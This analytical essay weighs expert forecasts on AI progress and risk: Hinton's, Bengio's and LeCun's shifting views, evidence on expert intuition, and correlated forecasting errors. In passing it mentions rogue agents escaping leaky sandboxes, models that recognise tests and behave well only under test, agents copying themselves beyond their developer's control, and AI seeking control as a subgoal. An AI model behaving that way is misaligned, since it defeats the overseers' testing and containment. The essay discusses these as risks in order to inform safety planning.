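In spring 2023 Hinton left Google and began to warn the public about AI. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and that he now thought they were very close to doing so.

Hinton explained why at a conference that May. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain. But language models have far fewer connections than a brain, and he thought they knew a thousand times as much as a person. Copies of a model can also run on many machines and share whatever each one learns, while a person who understands quantum mechanics can pass on that understanding only through a long and painful process. He feared that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon learn that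 gaining control helps with almost any goal.

Hinton already had half of this argument in 2018. He told Ford that people can't share what they know by copying the strengths of their neural connections, because no two brains are wired alike. This implies that machines with identical networks can share knowledge that way. His main change of mind over the next five years was about how well the machines learned.

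Bengio describes his own reversal in more detail in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He recalls that he used to think human-level AI was decades or centuries away and so imagined it would work quite differently from current systems, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms for it. He read a draft of a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, another of Ford's interviewees, on the danger of losing control of AI. He understood the argument but carried on as before.

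When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 was obviously better at deliberate reasoning, though he and others had written papers arguing that an ingredient for it was missing. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had added computing power and data without changing anything fundamental. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, and signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

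Bengio's belief in a bottleneck had supported his belief that the danger was remote, so when he gave up the first, he no longer held the second. He says feelings mattered too, because scientists want to think their work does good and take comfort in arguments that let them. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had known some of the safety arguments but did not take them seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. AI experts therefore have a motive, which most outsiders lack, to accept reassuring arguments. Someone who has become famous for warnings may acquire the opposite motive, and Bengio admits he is probably still biased.

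LeCun saw the same models and did not change his mind. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for Fortune that October in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, after incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed-off computer environments meant to contain such agents. In his view, the incidents were failures of ordinary security engineering, which better engineering can prevent.

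### The argument for discounting the experts

Someone who has followed the record since 2018 might reason like this:

1. The leading researchers of 2018 misjudged how AI would advance and how soon.
2. Forecasts about alignment depend on how AI will advance and how soon.
3. So those researchers' forecasts about alignment deserve less weight.

The first premise is true of only some of the claims. The researchers were mostly right about what the machines of 2018 lacked, but had mixed success predicting how machines would acquire it. Their timelines were far too cautious for language and mathematics, but not for robots.

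A few famous people are also a poor sample, and Ford's group expected human-level AI much later than ordinary researchers did. A broader sample only partly improves the field's record, because ordinary researchers also underestimated progress in language and code.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the forecast. "Alignment can wait" is largely a claim about timing. LeCun's idea that developers would train machines to behave well, as parents train children, is a claim about method, and it has held up fairly well so far. Companies do shape chatbots' behaviour by training them on people's preferences instead of writing out all their goals. No one yet knows whether such training will still work on a system much more capable than its trainers. LeCun's remark about testosterone and Hinton's fear about subgoals don't depend on dates or training methods, so a poor record of forecasting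 those is no reason to reject either view.

The AI Impacts surveys offer a rough check. They asked researchers to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point, and to give the probability that its long-run effect would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although the expected date moved 13 years closer between the last two surveys. For many researchers, the chance of disaster evidently doesn't depend much on when human-level AI comes. (Another possibility is that 5 per cent is simply what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".)

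No group of outsiders has a better record than the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, members of the public did much worse than experts, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did. A sensible way to discount an expert's forecast is therefore to widen the range around it. A reader who learns that experts were wrong to expect slow progress in language should give more probability to early dates than the experts did, but has no reason to be sure of them.

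Hinton and Bengio also misjudged the timing, so anyone who dismisses LeCun's calm because of his record should give their warnings somewhat less weight too. Bengio replies that uncertainty is itself a reason for precaution. He recalls a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about the prospect of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi, who achieved the first one three years later, gave it about a 10 per cent chance at the time. He thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and prepare.

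The example is well chosen, since a nuclear chain reaction proved possible. But Szilard's reasoning would have been sound even if the reaction had proved impossible, because a 10 per cent chance of an atomic bomb was worth preparing for.

### When expert intuition can be trusted

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying how professional judgement fails, while Gary Klein studied how it succeeds, for example when a fire commander senses that a building is about to collapse. They set out to write about their disagreements and found few. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concludes that reliable intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide valid cues and enough opportunity for the expert to learn them.

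Some nurses can tell that a premature baby is developing an infection before the blood test shows it, because infected babies share signs and an experienced nurse has seen many cases and soon learned which babies were ill. Stock traders can't learn this way, because the price already reflects any public sign of how a share will do. Confidence is a poor guide to whether a hunch is right, since wrong hunches feel the same as right ones. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback experts learn from must be immediate and accurate.

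Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts and published the results in 2005. Kahneman and Klein cite his finding that the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the task itself, because history is too complex to forecast that far ahead.

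Tetlock also found that simple trend extrapolations were more accurate than most of the experts, and that the experts most in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident. Experts who explained everything by one big idea forecast less accurately than those who drew on many. Several of Ford's interviewees had built their careers on one big idea, which may help in making discoveries but, on Tetlock's evidence, is a bad way to forecast.

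Kahneman and Klein observe that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not others. An auditor, for example, may judge unpaid bills well and signs of fraud badly. This seems true of AI researchers too.

| Kind of claim | Feedback researchers get | How the 2018 claims did | Weight an individual expert deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| What current systems cannot do (absence claim) | Hours or days, over many trials | Mostly right | A lot, until new systems come out |
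| What AI needs in order to progress (need claim) | Years | Mixed; many undecided | Some, if the expert says what it is needed for |
| Which methods will or won't work (route claim) | Years, with few trials in a career | Mixed; worst when ruling a method out | Little |
| How long it will take (timing claim) | Years or decades | Far too slow for language and mathematics, better for robots | Little; a trend or a median of many forecasts is better |
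| Whether AI more capable than people will act as intended | None yet | Cannot be scored | As much as the supporting argument earns |

The last row may change, because researchers who test current models for deception or disobedience get quick feedback and may become as good at spotting trouble as the nurses. But Kahneman and Klein warn that experienced people can meet a case unlike any they have learned from, as when firefighters enter a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding. A system more capable than its testers might be such a case.

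Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor whose hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid were often right. He checked them by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, which infected the patients and made his predictions come true. Similarly, an AI model may repeatedly pass tests because it recognises them and behaves well, and its developer may become confident for a bad reason. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could.

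These conditions apply to judgements that come to mind without explicit reasoning, and most of Ford's interviewees probably arrived at their dates that way. When an expert sets out an argument, other people can check it.

### Why eighteen experts may count as two

Averaging many forecasts reduces individual errors, but not the errors that everyone shares. Suppose that $n$ experts are equally accurate, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$. Their average is then as accurate as that of

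$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

experts whose errors are independent. If the 18 people who gave Ford a date had errors with a correlation of 0.5, they would count as $18/9.5 \approx 1.9$ independent experts. Half of the variance in each person's error would come from something they all had in common, and asking more people of the same kind would not remove it.

| Correlation between errors | Ford's 18 guesses count as | The 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 count as |
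|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 2,778 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Nobody knows how strongly experts' errors are correlated, and we can't measure this from their forecasts of a single event, because the error they share stays hidden until the event happens. There are reasons to think the correlation is substantial. Hinton told Ford that LeCun had briefly been his postdoctoral researcher, and that he, LeCun and Bengio used to meet in small groups to share unpublished ideas. Most AI researchers read the same papers and remember the same disappointments. But Ford's interviewees gave such different dates that they were hardly copying one another.

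Given the formula, it seems worth looking for people who would make different mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5, one outsider as accurate as any of the 18, but with errors unrelated to theirs, should get about a third of the total weight. That would raise the count from 1.9 to 2.9, while a simple average of all 19 would raise it only to 2.1. However, it is difficult to find an outsider who is that accurate.

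The same caution applies to apparent agreement about danger. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they had invited 182 people, some found by searching for papers on AI that improves itself and others through participants' recommendations. Researchers who consider the subject a waste of time are less likely to write such papers or accept such an invitation.

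The interviews are more informative about disagreement. The academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than the researchers at leading AI companies. Company researchers see models that outsiders don't, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also work among people who have bet their careers on rapid progress. If this leads them to make similar errors, ten more interviews at the same companies would add little.

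### Trends, tournaments and arguments

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* is sceptical of forecasting methods, because too few long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates to show which methods work. It still finds predictive value in the growth of computing power, in investment and in scaling laws. Extending these trends is a good way to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. Extending trends is much less useful for forecasting alignment, because there is no agreed measure of alignment to plot. A falling rate of bad behaviour in tests might mean that models have become safer or better at recognising tests.

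Forecasting tournaments have a different problem, because their scores can hardly show who judges the risk of extinction better. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap. The forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and the experts' Brier penalty would then be 0.0009 and the superforecasters' about 0.00001. Both penalties are close to zero, although the experts thought the danger about eight times as great.

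Forecasting tournaments are more useful for questions that resolve sooner, such as whether an AI agent will copy itself to a computer outside its developer's control by a certain date. Scores on a series of such questions would at least show which forecasters understand how AI systems misbehave.

Readers can still examine an expert's arguments without first deciding how much to trust the expert. For example, a reader didn't need Pearl's expertise on causation to ask whether a machine trained on text has only observations to learn from.

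Arguments can't replace a track record, though, because an argument about systems that don't exist can be persuasive and wrong for decades before anyone finds out. It helps to separate the premises people can check now from those they can't, and to rely on experts mainly for the first kind.

RAND's study suggests that governments use forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war or a terrorist attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. The study also recommends choosing in advance which events would make planners stop assuming they have plenty of time. Its examples include AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research. A rule like this reduces how much governments need to trust any expert's date, though they would still need someone to tell them honestly when the event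 had occurred.

### Waiting for a missing ability

LeCun still draws conclusions about AI's risks from the abilities it lacks. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July 2026 that he considered language models a dead end and was betting on world models. That October he told an audience in Seoul that AI could prove theorems and pass professional exams, but that robots still struggled with chores a ten-year-old can do without training, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). The Korean article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying at the same event that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He opposed calls to slow AI development, saying that AI would improve gradually and that, with proper safety standards, developing it would be safer than building jets.

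LeCun's claim about robots deserves a lot of weight because he works on the problem and sees the failures, and Brooks, who agrees with him about little else, describes them in much the same way. His claim that the answer lies in world models deserves less, because it is a forecast about a method and his company depends on it. The claim that AI will never make a sudden leap is about timing, which individual experts have predicted badly.

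The conclusion also holds only if a machine must understand the physical world before it can become dangerous, which LeCun doesn't establish. Hinton objects that a machine that can't pull levers can still persuade people to pull them. Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that a system would need to match people only in AI research, because hundreds of thousands of copies could then work on better AI, including better robots.

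LeCun's account strengthens this objection. According to 박, he said that current AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, which are two of the main skills that AI research requires. Epoch AI's experiment with a new training method showed that models still lacked other necessary skills in late 2026. Bengio's condition had therefore not been met, but meeting it would not require better robots.

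A missing ability justifies waiting only if it will stay missing for long enough. Suppose a dangerous ability is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years, and learning to make it safe takes ten years. If the work starts today, there is a 25 per cent chance that the ability arrives before the work is finished. If it starts in ten years, the chance is 50 per cent. Somebody with these beliefs could give 20 years as their best guess for when the ability will arrive and still have good reason to start now. Bengio makes a similar point about laws and treaties, which can take decades to put in place.

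LeCun could answer that safety work begun too early will be wasted, because nobody knows what the dangerous system will look like. He would be right about some of it. A safety method designed for AlphaGo in 2018, for example, would probably have been little use for ChatGPT. But researchers can already use existing systems to study deception and ways of containing agents.

People can make the same argument for waiting about other abilities, such as continual learning. Today's models are poor at it, and a system that forgets each day's lessons may well be less able to carry out a long plan against its developers. That is a reason to worry less about today's models, but not to put off alignment research, because adding continual learning would make the problem harder. Developers test a model before they release it, and a model that kept learning after release could change in ways the tests didn't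 cover.
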